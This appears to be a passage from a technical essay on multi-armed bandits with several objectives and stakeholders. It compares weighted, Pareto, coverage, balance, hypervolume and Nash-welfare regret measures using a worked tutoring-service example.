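Many users never get to say what weights they would choose. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees usually choose the weights for recommender systems, based on experiments, user surveys and their own judgment. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a "like". Internal evidence later showed that the high weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

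A weight may also reflect something other than importance. In the model that Milli and colleagues analyze, the best weight on a behavior such as a click or a "like" depends both on how well the behavior indicates what users value and on how accurately the system can predict it. The tutoring service might reduce the weight on word problems if those scores were unreliable. If the weight on calculation then rose above 4/7, the service would switch from B to A, even if nobody thought word problems had become less important.

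Some platforms let an algorithm set the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a method that chooses weights to maximize an overall goal, such as growth or long-term user retention. A policy with low regret under those weights serves the platform's goal but may not serve a user with other priorities.

#### Surveys

Researchers can ask people directly for their own weights. In one method, swing weighting, they ask how much a person values moving each objective from its worst level to its best. Stating the range also fixes the units. For the tutoring service, they might ask whether it matters more to raise calculation from 0.20 to 0.90 or to raise word problems by the same amount.

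Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, tested how stable such answers are. They asked 220 people in Germany to weight nine aspects of health and wellbeing, such as pain, mobility and loneliness, and repeated the survey two weeks later. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times. Agreement between a person's two sets of weights was poor for five aspects and moderate for the other four.

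The group averages hardly changed between the two surveys because individual changes largely canceled out. The survey turns people's answers into a loss of value for each level of each aspect, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, and the average losses differed by only 0.004. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that individuals' weights are stable, and a learner that personalizes its choices needs the individual weights.

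Smaller studies of expert panels found better agreement. In *Combining multicriteria decision analysis, ethics and health technology assessment*, panelists weighted criteria for judging a medical treatment on a scale from 1 to 5. When they repeated the weighting, about half of the 120 weights were identical and 10% differed by two points. The weights were less reproducible than the panelists' scores for the treatment. In *Bridging health technology assessment (HTA) with multicriteria decision analyses (MCDA)*, a Canadian committee's weights and scores were about equally consistent, and both were fairly reliable.

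#### Choices between cases

Another approach is to have people choose between specific cases and then find the weights that best explain their choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) points out that standard methods of this kind assume stable preferences, and often a weighted sum as well.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested the stability assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some questions came up repeatedly. On the cases that divided participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, answers to the uncontroversial cases were more than 99% consistent.

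The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models would choose the same patient. In the larger study, with 52 participants, linear models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on 83% of all possible cases, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few answers, since the models agreed on only 89% of cases even for simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. The comparison also understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions rather than just one. Still, much of what looks like a difference between two people's weights could be variation within each person.

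Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the case, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and models fitted to different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions increased. Some people seemed to use fewer of the patients' characteristics as they went on, while others changed without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by fatigue or inattention. The choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred.

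Many of these changes may matter little. Boerstler and colleagues found that people were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, so either choice was about equally good by those weights. Similarly, in the tutoring example, if a person's weight on calculation moves from 0.55 to 0.60, the best exercise changes from B to A, but using the wrong one lowers the weighted score by at most 0.02 per student. A move from 0.8 to 0.2 would matter much more, because giving A to someone who now prefers C lowers the score by 0.42.

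#### Averaging

An organization that needs a single set of weights often averages the weights that different people choose. For *Prioritisation of food-borne parasites in Europe, 2016*, experts divided 100 points among the criteria, and the organizers averaged the points to produce one ranking of parasites.

The average of Ana's and Ben's weights is (0.5, 0.5), which the service uses. Its weights could therefore come from a careful survey of both people and still match neither. The average of their personal regrets is 1,640 under P and 1,680 under Q, which is 1,600 more than the reported regret for each policy. The extra 1,600 is the average loss from giving everyone B when Ana would choose A and Ben would choose C. Since this loss is the same for every policy, regret calculated with the average weights ranks policies correctly by average personal regret, but it leaves out most of the loss.

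The result also depends on whom the organization asks. If it surveys two people like Ana for every one like Ben, the average weight on calculation is 0.6, and A becomes the best exercise. If the organization then settles on A, Ana loses nothing, and Ben loses 0.42 per student, or 4,200 over the year.

*Determining essential priorities for future investigation*, a plan for ranking research questions in cancer treatment, takes weights only from interventional oncologists, who provide the treatments in question. Its organizers chose this to reflect the specialists' expertise, but patients with other priorities would have no influence on the weights. The choice of group matters less if groups agree. *Stakeholder priorities for sustaining operations and maintenance of school sanitation facilities*, a study in Kampala, found no statistically significant difference between stakeholder groups in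 the weights they gave to the main areas.

### Does personalization solve the problem?

If the service can give different students different exercises, Ana and Ben don't have to agree. Suppose half of the 10,000 students attend Ana's school and half attend Ben's. The service tests each exercise on 400 students, split evenly between the schools, and then gives A to the rest of Ana's students and C to the rest of Ben's. If we judge each school's results by its own head's weights, the total regret is 232, compared with 1,640 under P. Ana's school does 434 points better than with the old exercise, but under P it would do 270 points worse.

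The service can compute a separate weighted sum for each school and measure regret against that school's best exercise. This is a strong reply to the objection that a weighted sum ignores differences between people.

The reply depends on the service knowing the weights well enough. If it mistook Ana's weights for Ben's, it would give her students C, which would lose 0.42 per student by her weights. Giving them B would lose only 0.16. If swapping the weights were the only mistake, personalization would do better than giving everyone B as long as swaps happened less than about 38% of the time. The instability that Moolla and colleagues found can't be converted directly into a swap rate, because a person can change the order of nine aspects without changing the best choice. But it is a reason to check elicited weights before relying on them.

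Many decisions also can't be personalized. In the kidney studies, only one of two patients can receive the organ, however accurately a system models each participant's views. A recommender system can show each user a different selection, but its weights also affect the people who produce the content. According to leaked Facebook documents cited by Milli and colleagues, European political parties felt that a change to Facebook's algorithm had forced them to be more negative.

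Even a decision about one student can involve several stakeholders. A parent may have Ana's weights and a teacher may have Ben's, but the student can do only one version of the exercise. Their losses, each measured by that person's own weights, then add up to at least 0.32, even if the service knows both sets of weights exactly. Dividing that loss between them requires a further rule, such as a welfare function or a bargain.

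## Does Pareto regret do without weights?

Ana and Ben disagree about whether students should do A or C, but there are exercises neither would choose. Suppose the service still has an early draft of B, with means of 0.55 on calculation and 0.50 on word problems. B scores 0.60 on both, so it is better than the draft whatever weights a person gives the two halves of the quiz. Pareto regret is meant to measure only such losses, so that nobody has to choose weights.

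B dominates the draft, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. No exercise dominates A, B, C or the old exercise, so these four are Pareto-optimal.

### The Pareto gap

Drugan and Nowe proposed the measure in 2013. The draft's Pareto gap is how much both of its means must rise, by the same amount, before no exercise dominates it. Adding 0.03 gives 0.58 and 0.53, and B is still better on both halves. Adding 0.05 gives 0.60 and 0.55, which ties with B on calculation. With any larger increase, the draft beats B on calculation and B no longer dominates it, so the gap is 0.05. The draft already beats A on word problems and C on calculation, so those two exercises don't affect the gap.

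The general formula is

Δ_P(a) = max over arms b of [min over objectives j of (μ_j(b) − μ_j(a))]

For each rival b, this takes the objective on which b has its smallest lead over a. It then picks the rival for which that smallest lead is largest. Arm a counts as one of its own rivals, with a lead of zero, so the gap is never negative. Pareto regret adds up the gaps in the same way as ordinary regret:

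Pareto regret = sum over all arms of Δ_P(a) · E[N(a)]

A policy that gave the draft to 400 students and a Pareto-optimal exercise to everyone else would have a Pareto regret of 20.

The calculation uses no weights, but it depends on units because it adds the same amount to every objective. Suppose a second draft has means of 0.50 and 0.57. Its gap is 0.03, so it ranks above the first draft, whose gap is 0.05. If the service marked word problems out of 4 instead of 1, the second draft's gap would be 0.10 and the first's would still be 0.05, which would reverse their order. Changing the units can alter the gaps of the other arms, but not which arms are Pareto-optimal.

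### Pareto UCB1

Drugan and Nowe also adapted UCB1 to several objectives. Their algorithm, Pareto UCB1, works as follows:

1. It plays every arm once.
2. Before each later round, it raises each arm's average on every objective by a bonus of √(2 ln(t·(D·m)^(1/4)) / n), where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the arm's number of plays, D is the number of objectives and m is the number of Pareto-optimal arms.
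3. It finds the arms that no other arm dominates on these raised averages.
4. It plays one of them at random, with equal probabilities.

The bonus is slightly larger than UCB1's because there are more averages that could mislead the learner. A learner that doesn't know m can use the total number of arms instead. The proof counts pulls of each dominated arm, as the proof for UCB1 does, and gives

Pareto regret ≤ 8 · (sum over dominated arms of ln(T·(D·m)^(1/4)) / Δ_P(a)) + (1 + π²/3) · (sum over dominated arms of Δ_P(a))

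With a single objective and a single best arm, this bound is the same as UCB1's. For A, B, C and the first draft, the Pareto regret bound is about 1,545 after 10,000 students. The largest possible Pareto regret is 500, so the bound is uninformative at this horizon, as UCB1's was.

In a simulation with 20 arms, four of them Pareto-optimal, Pareto UCB1 gave each of those four 17% to 18% of the plays. An algorithm that alternated among 11 sets of linear weights gave each of them between 8% and 17%.

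If the service offers only A, B and C, no exercise dominates another, so Pareto UCB1 keeps choosing among them at random, and each goes to about a third of the students. Its Pareto regret is essentially zero, but its expected total on each half of the quiz is about 5,667, compared with 6,000 from always using B.

### Losses that Pareto regret misses

P, Q, a policy that always plays A, and keeping the old exercise all have zero Pareto regret. We would expect this from a measure that doesn't favor one set of preferences over another, since Ana would choose A for everyone. But Pareto regret can also be zero when everyone would agree that something is wrong.

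Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, give an example with two arms whose means are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first dominates the second, yet the second has a Pareto gap of zero because any increase, however small, puts it ahead on the first objective. In the tutoring example, a faulty copy of A might have means of 0.90 on calculation and 0.10 on word problems. If all 10,000 students got it instead of A, they would lose 1,000 points on word problems and gain nothing, but the Pareto regret would be zero. Pareto regret also understates the loss when the arms nearly tie. If the faulty copy scored 0.89 on calculation, its Pareto regret would be only 100.

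Davoodi and Maghsudi describe a similar case with three arms at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first two arms dominate the third, but its gap is zero and Pareto UCB1 keeps playing it.

A sequence of Pareto-optimal arms can also give a poor total. Park, Ann and Oh (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Linear Contextual Bandit*, compare two learners that each play three Pareto-optimal arms. Both have zero Pareto regret, but one collects a total of (1.3, 1.3) and the other (1.6, 1.7). To address this, they define the effective Pareto gap, which compares each arm with mixtures of arms as well as with single arms. This gap is zero only for arms that some set of weights would select, apart from ties like the one in Guan and Xu's example.

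The old exercise has an effective gap of about 0.007, because giving A to 5/14 of students and B to the rest would score that much higher on each half. Keeping the old exercise for a year therefore has an effective Pareto regret of about 71.

Effective Pareto regret still misses some losses. If the service alternates between A and C, its effective Pareto regret is zero, but it totals 5,500 points on each half, while B would total 6,000. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that an arm's effective Pareto gap equals the smallest scalarized gap it has under any choice of weights. Adding up these gaps therefore measures each round with the weights most favorable to the arm played. When a student gets A, the weights can be Ana's, and when the next student gets C, they can be Ben's. No single person has both sets of weights. Anyone who cares about the totals would prefer B to the alternation,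 whatever their weights. Even Ana, who would rather have A throughout, gets 500 more points from B.

### Comparing totals

Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*, avoid this problem with a definition designed for adversarial bandits, in which an opponent can set the rewards arbitrarily in every round. Because these bandits have no fixed means from which to compute gaps, the definition uses the total rewards that each arm would have given over the whole run. The regret is the smallest amount that, when added to the learner's total on every objective, leaves that total undominated by any arm's total.

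The definition also works when the means are fixed. P collects 5,960 on each half, so it needs another 40 to match B. The next table compares the measures, using expected totals. For the last column, the learner's total is also compared with mixtures of arms. By the same minimax argument, the value in that column equals the lowest scalarized regret that any one set of weights gives for the whole run.

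| Policy | Pareto regret | Effective Pareto regret | Xu and Klabjan's version | Lowest regret under any one set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old exercise | 0 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0 | 0 | 333 | 333 |
| A and C alternately | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Q scores zero even in the last column because someone who puts a weight of 4/7 on calculation finds A and B equally good, and Q uses only those two.

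Xu and Klabjan proved that their Pareto regret is never larger than the learner's ordinary regret on any single objective. If a learner is 300 points behind the best arm on calculation, adding anything over 300 to its totals puts it ahead there, so its Pareto regret is at most 300. A learner can therefore keep its Pareto regret low by running an ordinary bandit algorithm on one objective and ignoring the others.

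Xu and Klabjan propose this. If the means are fixed, their algorithm uses UCB and has regret of order log T. Otherwise, it uses a method designed for adversarial rewards and has regret of order √T. No algorithm can improve on either rate. When the learner doesn't know whether the means are fixed, a second algorithm achieves (log T)² if they are and √T if they aren't. Pareto UCB1 is much less robust. An opponent who reduces some of the rewards, by a total that grows only like log T, can make it spend nearly all rounds playing an arm that every other arm dominates.

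### The easiest objective

One might expect learning to become harder as the number of objectives grows, and Pareto UCB1's bound does increase slightly with it. Guan and Xu proved that Pareto regret, in Drugan and Nowe's original sense, doesn't have to grow. For each objective, take the lead of the best arm over the second best, and let g be the largest of these leads. Their algorithm satisfies

Pareto regret ≤ 64 · K · ln T / g + (terms that do not grow with T)

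where K is the number of arms. Suppose the best arm leads by 0.001 on one objective and by 1 on another. Ordinary regret on the first objective would be of the order of 1,000 times ln T, but Pareto regret follows the second objective, where the best arm is easy to find.

The theorem requires at least one objective with a unique best arm. Guan and Xu also assume that any arm that is best on some objective is Pareto-optimal, which excludes cases like the faulty copy of A that ties with A on calculation.

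The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every arm on every objective, with a radius of √(2 ln T / n) after n pulls. On each objective, it finds the two arms with the highest upper limits. It picks the objective on which these two intervals are widest and pulls whichever of the two arms it has tried less. Once one arm's interval lies entirely above all the others on some objective, it plays that arm for the rest of the run.

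Committing to this arm adds no further regret, because an arm that is best on any objective has a Pareto gap of zero, so the proof only has to bound the regret from earlier pulls. Each of those pulls adds at most four times the arm's radius, since an arm with a larger gap could not still be in contention. As long as no objective has a clear winner, the pulled arm has a radius of at least g/4. This limits each arm to about 32 ln T / g² pulls, and summing four times the radius over those pulls gives a regret of about 64 ln T / g per arm.

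In general, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, because when all the objectives are identical, the problem is an ordinary bandit problem and the Lai–Robbins lower bound applies.

Guan and Xu tested the difference in simulations with 20 arms and a million rounds. They placed dominated arms just below one of the two Pareto-optimal arms on one objective. When they increased the number of these arms from 1 to 12, Pareto UCB1's regret rose from about 3,050 to 8,800 because it kept pulling them. The new algorithm's regret fell from 427 to 222 because the added arms replaced worse ones, which reduced the regret from exploration.

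The result is as informative about Pareto regret as about learning. In the tutoring example, A leads by 0.30 on calculation and C leads by 0.30 on word problems. The algorithm would settle on whichever of the two it confirmed first, and could not settle on B because B isn't the best on either half. Depending on luck, either Ana or Ben would then lose 0.42 per student, by their own weights, for the rest of the run. On real music and video data, the algorithm also settled on a single Pareto-optimal arm in nearly all rounds.

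Adding an objective can reduce an arm's Pareto gap but never increase it, because the arm gains another objective on which it can beat the others. If the service also recorded how quickly students finish, and the draft of B was the quickest exercise, the draft would become Pareto-optimal and its regret would be zero. Someone still has to choose which objectives to include, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of weights.

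### Coverage regret

Davoodi and Maghsudi object that a learner can ignore all but one objective and still achieve low Pareto regret. They propose two requirements for a learner that chooses a set of arms in each round:

- **Coverage-regret.** For every Pareto-optimal arm, there must be a way to pick one arm from each round's set so that the total of the picks is at most R below that arm's total on every objective.
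- **Adjustment-regret.** For each arm in each set, find the smallest amount that would make it at least as good as some Pareto-optimal arm on every objective. The sum of these amounts must be at most R times the number of Pareto-optimal arms.

The coverage requirement stops the learner from ignoring part of the trade-off, and the adjustment requirement stops it from covering everything by including bad arms. The adjustment is also stricter than the Pareto gap. The draft of B needs an adjustment of 0.10 to match B on both halves, while its Pareto gap is only 0.05, which is enough to match B on one. In Guan and Xu's example, the arm at (1, 0) needs an adjustment of 1, while its Pareto gap is 0.

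This approach is much more demanding because the learner must be able to play a set of arms at once. A website can do this by showing several items, but a student who does only one version of the exercise can't. Davoodi and Maghsudi prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3) for K arms, which grows faster than √T.

Their algorithm tests all arms equally often, then looks for the smallest set of arms that covers the rest. One arm covers another if its averages, plus a fixed margin, are at least as good on every objective. The algorithm plays the whole set for the remaining rounds. Finding the smallest set can take exponential time, and a faster approximate method adds a factor of log K to the regret bound.

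The margin shrinks slowly. With three exercises and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 590 test rounds and a margin of about 0.35. Neither A nor C is more than 0.30 better than B on either half, so the algorithm would almost certainly keep only B. It would need a much longer run to keep all three exercises. Davoodi and Maghsudi's experiments used 100 million rounds to reduce the margin to about 0.04.

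They also analyze a version that, after testing, plays a randomly chosen arm from the set in each round. They compare it with the average reward of a diverse group of Pareto-optimal arms, which in the long run includes every Pareto-optimal arm. For A, B and C, that average is 0.567 on each half. B scores higher on both, so a learner could match the average and still score 333 fewer points on each half than B would over 10,000 students.

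### Balance among Pareto-optimal arms

Another response is to require the learner to use all the Pareto-optimal arms about equally. Drugan and Nowe measured imbalance by the variance of these arms' pull counts. Xu (2026), in *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits*, instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split over the m Pareto-optimal arms to the learner's actual split:

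F = (1/m) · (sum over Pareto-optimal arms of ln(T / (m·N(a))))

F is zero if every Pareto-optimal arm gets T/m pulls. It is infinite if any of them gets none, so Xu's learner starts by pulling every arm twice.

Let N_dom be the number of pulls of dominated arms, and let q(a) be arm a's share of the remaining pulls. Then N(a) = (T − N_dom)·q(a), and substituting this into the formula splits F exactly into two parts:

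F = −ln(1 − N_dom/T) + (1/m) · (sum over Pareto-optimal arms of ln(1 / (m·q(a))))

The first part of F is the penalty for using dominated arms, and the second is the imbalance among the other arms. If the service gives the draft to 400 students and splits the rest evenly among A, B and C, F is 0.041, all from the first part. P never uses the draft but gives B to 9,200 students, so its F is 1.08, all from the second part. Q never uses C, so its F is infinite.

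Unlike Pareto regret, the first part counts every dominated arm equally, however small its gap. It would therefore count every student who got the faulty copy of A.

Xu's algorithm scores each arm, giving higher scores to arms it has rarely played and lower scores to arms that the results suggest are dominated by another. It then chooses at random between the two arms with the highest scores. If small changes in the means would not alter which arms are Pareto-optimal, the expected value of F falls like log T / T, and no algorithm that performs well on all such problems can make it fall faster in general. The Pareto regret of Xu's algorithm is also logarithmic.

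The value of balance depends on what the arms are. If they are creators who depend on a platform for their audience, an even split may be fair to them. Here the arms are exercises, so fairness to them is not a concern. An even split of A, B and C gets a perfect score of F = 0, but its total is 293 points lower than P's on each half of the quiz.

An even split can also change abruptly when an arm's mean changes slightly. Xu considers two arms with means of (0, ε) and (g, 0), where g is positive. If ε is zero, the second arm dominates the first, so the first should get no pulls. If ε is slightly above zero, both are Pareto-optimal and the first should get half the pulls. Xu proves that F must fall more slowly than log T / T at such a boundary. An even split is also questionable in practice, because a tiny advantage on one objective can give an otherwise poor arm a full share.

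Davoodi and Maghsudi point out that clustering creates a further problem for Drugan and Nowe's version of fairness. Suppose the service writes eight versions of A, each very slightly better than the next on one half and slightly worse on the other. With B and C, that makes ten Pareto-optimal exercises. Playing all ten equally would give 80% of students a version of A, for totals of about 8,000 on calculation and 3,100 on word problems. Ana would be pleased and Ben would not. Nobody has chosen to favor calculation, but the number of versions has in effect become a weight.

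Ann and Oh (2026), in *Blessings of Multiple Good Arms in Multi-Objective Linear Bandits*, define fairness across objectives instead of arms. For each set of weights, they compute the expected share of rounds in which the learner plays an arm within ε of the best for those weights. Their index is the lowest such share over all weights. With ε = 0.02, an even split of A, B and C scores 33%, because someone who cares only about one half gets their best exercise a third of the time. P scores 4% and Q scores zero.

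This index handles clusters better because it would count all eight variations on A together for someone who cares about calculation. Playing the ten exercises equally often would score only 10%, which is C's share of the plays.

Ann and Oh's algorithm draws random weights in each round and plays the arm that looks best under those weights. It needs little deliberate exploration if every objective has a good arm, because favoring different objectives in different rounds already provides varied data. Ann and Oh prove an effective Pareto regret of order √T and a positive lower limit on the index, assuming this condition and a linear model of the rewards.

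However, someone has to choose the distribution the algorithm draws the weights from. If every weight on calculation from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then in the long run about 43% of students get A, 43% get C and 14% get B. The expected total on each half is then about 5,571, which is 429 below B's. This variety improves the score on the index even if everyone affected would prefer B to the mixture.

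### Hypervolume regret

Hypervolume measures how much of the trade-off a set of arms covers. With two objectives, each arm's pair of means and a fixed reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area these rectangles cover together. With the reference point at (0, 0), it is 0.48 for A, B and C, 0.42 for A and B, and 0.18 for A alone. Hypervolume regret is the area still missing. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves bounds on cumulative hypervolume regret for learners that score options with a different random scalarization at each step.

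The measure suits a learner that has to present several options together, as in *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (2026). It suits the tutoring service less well because, if the area depends only on which exercises the service has tried, it reaches its maximum after three students, regardless of which exercises the other 9,997 get. Shi therefore reports hypervolume to measure how well the learner has covered the trade-offs, and scalarized regret to measure losses under a chosen preference.

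Hypervolume also depends on the reference point, which can be any point worse than every possible result. With the reference point at (0, 0), adding B to A and C increases the area by 0.16, while adding C to A and B increases it by 0.06. With the reference point at (−1, −1), B still adds 0.16, but C adds 0.36. Moving the reference point farther away therefore raises the value of extreme exercises relative to compromises.

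### The case for Pareto regret

The best argument for Pareto regret is that it detects losses that every stakeholder would recognize, whatever their weights. B leads the draft by 0.05 on one half and 0.10 on the other, and any weighted average of these leads is at least 0.05, so everyone loses at least that much for each student who gets the draft. The same reasoning applies to any arm, so a policy's Pareto regret is never larger than any stakeholder's personal regret. A service with fifty draft exercises could use Pareto regret to discard many of them before asking Ana and Ben for their weights.

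Although a positive Pareto regret proves that everyone has lost something, a Pareto regret of zero does not limit how much anyone has lost.

Comparing totals strengthens the argument because it also detects waste spread over several arms. Of the 1,640 points that Ana and Ben each lose under P, 40 are waste by either person's weights, because always using B would avoid losing them. The other 1,600 come from their disagreement, and the service can reduce that part of Ana's loss only by giving more students A, which increases Ben's loss.

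## Can regret show who bears the losses?

A single regret figure cannot show who bears the losses, because it adds together the losses of different stakeholders and different students. Stakeholders such as Ana and Ben value the same student's result differently, so a choice that is worse for one may be better for the other. Students arrive one after another, and the early ones do inferior exercises so that later ones can avoid them. Researchers have proposed measures for both cases, and some have nearly the same name, although one compares stakeholders and another compares rounds.

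### The product of utilities

*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) studies a bandit problem in which each pull gives a separate reward to every stakeholder. In its example, four people get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and six others get the reverse. A learner that maximizes the total reward always plays the second arm, so the first four people never get anything.

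Hossain and colleagues instead let the learner choose a probability for each arm. A stakeholder's utility is the expected reward under those probabilities, and the learner tries to maximize the product of all the utilities, which economists call Nash social welfare. If the first arm has probability p, the product is p⁴ · (1 − p)⁶. It is largest at p = 0.4, so each side gets its preferred arm in proportion to its numbers. Regret is the welfare lost compared with the best probabilities:

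welfare regret = sum over rounds of (largest possible product − product under the learner's probabilities)

Ana values A at 0.76, B at 0.60 and C at 0.34, while Ben values A at 0.34, B at 0.60 and C at 0.76. The product of their utilities is therefore 0.36 for B and 0.258 for both A and C. No mixture has a higher product than B, because the two utilities never sum to more than 1.20, and two numbers with that sum have their largest product when both are 0.60.

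The calculation uses the probabilities before the draw, so randomizing can change the result. If P tests the three exercises in a fixed rotation, the 800 students who get A or C add 0.102 each, for a welfare regret of 81. If P instead draws an exercise at random for each of the first 1,200 students, Ana and Ben both have an expected utility of 0.567 in every test round, and welfare regret is only 47. Yet each exercise goes to the same number of students on average under both methods, and neither Ana nor Ben is better off with random draws.

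Welfare regret also depends on the number of stakeholders. With ten heads like Ana and ten like Ben, the largest product is 0.60²⁰, or about 0.00004, so even the worst policy's welfare regret would be below 0.4 for the year. Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) use this property in their proof in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*. When many stakeholders are well below the maximum reward, even on optimistic estimates, the product is so small that the round adds almost no regret.

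The lowest-regret algorithm of Hossain and colleagues has regret of order √T, but in every round it must solve an optimization problem with no known efficient solution. Jones and colleagues avoid this difficulty by adding a bonus to each stakeholder's estimated reward from each arm and maximizing the product of the raised estimates, which standard methods can do quickly. With N stakeholders and K arms, their regret is of order √(NKT) + NK, up to logarithmic factors.

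*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to Ana and Ben's situation, since each stakeholder has their own weights on several objectives. The stakeholders are also separate learners, who share estimates over a network whose connections change randomly. Wang and Xu prove a bound of order T^(3/4) for welfare regret and √T for Pareto regret, and attribute the difference to fairness. But these are upper bounds for two particular algorithms, so they don't prove that fairness slows learning. The bound of Jones and colleagues, for one learner who sees everybody's rewards, grows only like √T.

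*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) considers a product of decision shares instead of utilities. A stakeholder's decision share is the probability of choosing one of that person's favorite arms. For Ana and Ben, this product is largest when A and C each have a probability of one half. Each person then has an expected utility of 0.55, which is less than B would give them. Always choosing B makes the product zero because B is nobody's favorite. Someone could still prefer the equal split because it gives each person an equal say.

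### Sorted weights and guaranteed minimums

A weighted sum can favor whoever is worst off if the weights follow the size of the losses. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Bandits*, do this with the generalized Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. It sorts the costs from largest to smallest and gives larger costs at least as much weight:

index = w₁ · (largest cost) + w₂ · (second-largest cost) + …, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …

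Shifting some cost from the person bearing more to the person bearing less never raises the index, provided the shift doesn't reverse their order. Equal weights give an ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on w₁ counts only the worst-off person.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues apply the index to objectives, but it works equally well for stakeholders. Each person's loss is then 1 minus their utility, and the ordinary Gini index for two people weights the larger loss by 3/4 and the smaller by 1/4. A gives Ana a loss of 0.24 and Ben a loss of 0.66, so its index is 0.555. C swaps the two losses and has the same index. B gives each of them a loss of 0.40, so its index is 0.40, and it is again the best choice.

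For this measure, regret is the index of the average costs over the run minus the index of the best mixture. The costs have to be averaged before the index is applied. If the service alternated between A and C, the index of the average costs would be 0.45, but the index computed for each student separately would be 0.555, the same as if everyone used A. The algorithm of Busa-Fekete and colleagues adjusts the probabilities of the arms slightly after each round, and its regret per round falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. They tested it on a battery controller that had to spread wear evenly over the cells, a task where the accumulated total matters.

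Another approach is to promise each stakeholder a minimum and report shortfalls separately. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025) guarantee each person a chosen fraction of the highest expected reward that person could get. They then define two regrets:

- **Fairness regret** adds up every stakeholder's shortfall from the guarantee in every round. Rewards above the guarantee don't offset shortfalls.
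- **Social welfare regret** is the difference in total utility between the best policy that meets all the guarantees and the learner.

Suppose the service guarantees Ana and Ben the utility they get from the old exercise, 0.65 for her and 0.50 for him. Among policies that meet both guarantees, the one with the highest total utility gives each student exercise A with probability 0.3125 and exercise B otherwise.

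| Policy | Social welfare regret | Fairness regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that meets the guarantees | 0 | 0 |
| P, with a fixed rotation of tests | −232.5 | 648 |
| Old exercise | 187.5 | 0 |

P has a negative welfare regret because it collects more in total than any policy that keeps the promises. A report with only that number would make P look excellent. The fairness regret reveals the problem, but it adds everyone's shortfalls together. Ana's shortfall accounts for 584 of the 648 points, so the service would have to report the shortfalls by person to show who bears them.

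Manupriya and colleagues give an algorithm with welfare regret of order √T and fairness regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, and prove that neither regret can in general grow more slowly than √T. They prefer explicit guarantees to maximizing a product of utilities because the product doesn't account for promises made in advance. If two people want opposite arms and are entitled to one third and two thirds of their maximum, maximizing the product still gives each of them half. But someone has to set the guarantees, and they may be impossible to meet, as they would be if both people in this example were promised 60%.

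### People who arrive one after another

In a clinical trial, each round is a different patient, and the losses from exploration fall mostly on those treated early. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure this with Nash regret. They replace the ordinary average of the expected rewards with the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product over all T rounds:

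Nash regret = μ⋆ − (E[μ(a₁)] · E[μ(a₂)] · … · E[μ(a_T)])^(1/T)

The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so Nash regret is at least as large as cumulative regret divided by T. Nash regret falls if a small amount of reward moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The two measures are close when all the rewards are similar. In the tutoring example, P loses 0.0040 per student by the ordinary average and about 0.0042 by Nash regret.

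Average regret and Nash regret can differ widely when one person's expected reward is close to zero. Barman and colleagues consider two arms, one with a mean of 1 and the other with a mean of (2e)^(−T), which is practically zero. UCB1 plays each arm once at the start, and playing the second arm once adds only about 1/T to the average regret. But the T-th root of (2e)^(−T) is 1/(2e), or about 0.18, so the Nash regret is at least about 0.82 however long the run is.

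Since Nash regret uses each person's expected reward before the draw, a lottery can reduce it without preventing any harm. Suppose C has a fault and every student who gets it scores zero. If P tests the exercises in a fixed order, 400 students have an expected score of zero, so the product is zero and the Nash regret is 0.60, its maximum. If P instead draws an exercise at random for each of the first 1,200 students, each has an expected score of 0.383 and the Nash regret is 0.031. About 400 students still score zero, so the lower Nash regret does not mean that few students were harmed. The lottery is arguably fairer, though, because it does not single out any student for the faulty exercise.

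Barman and colleagues also consider multiplying the rewards in each run and then averaging over runs. They reject this version as their main measure because one pull of an arm with mean zero would raise the regret in that run to its maximum, and nothing later could reduce it.

Averaging over runs before taking the geometric mean hides the bad runs. With pass-or-fail results, P settles on an inferior exercise in 13% of runs, yet every student after the test has the same expected pass rate of 0.5935. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies Nash regret along individual runs, but leaves open how it behaves with several stakeholders.

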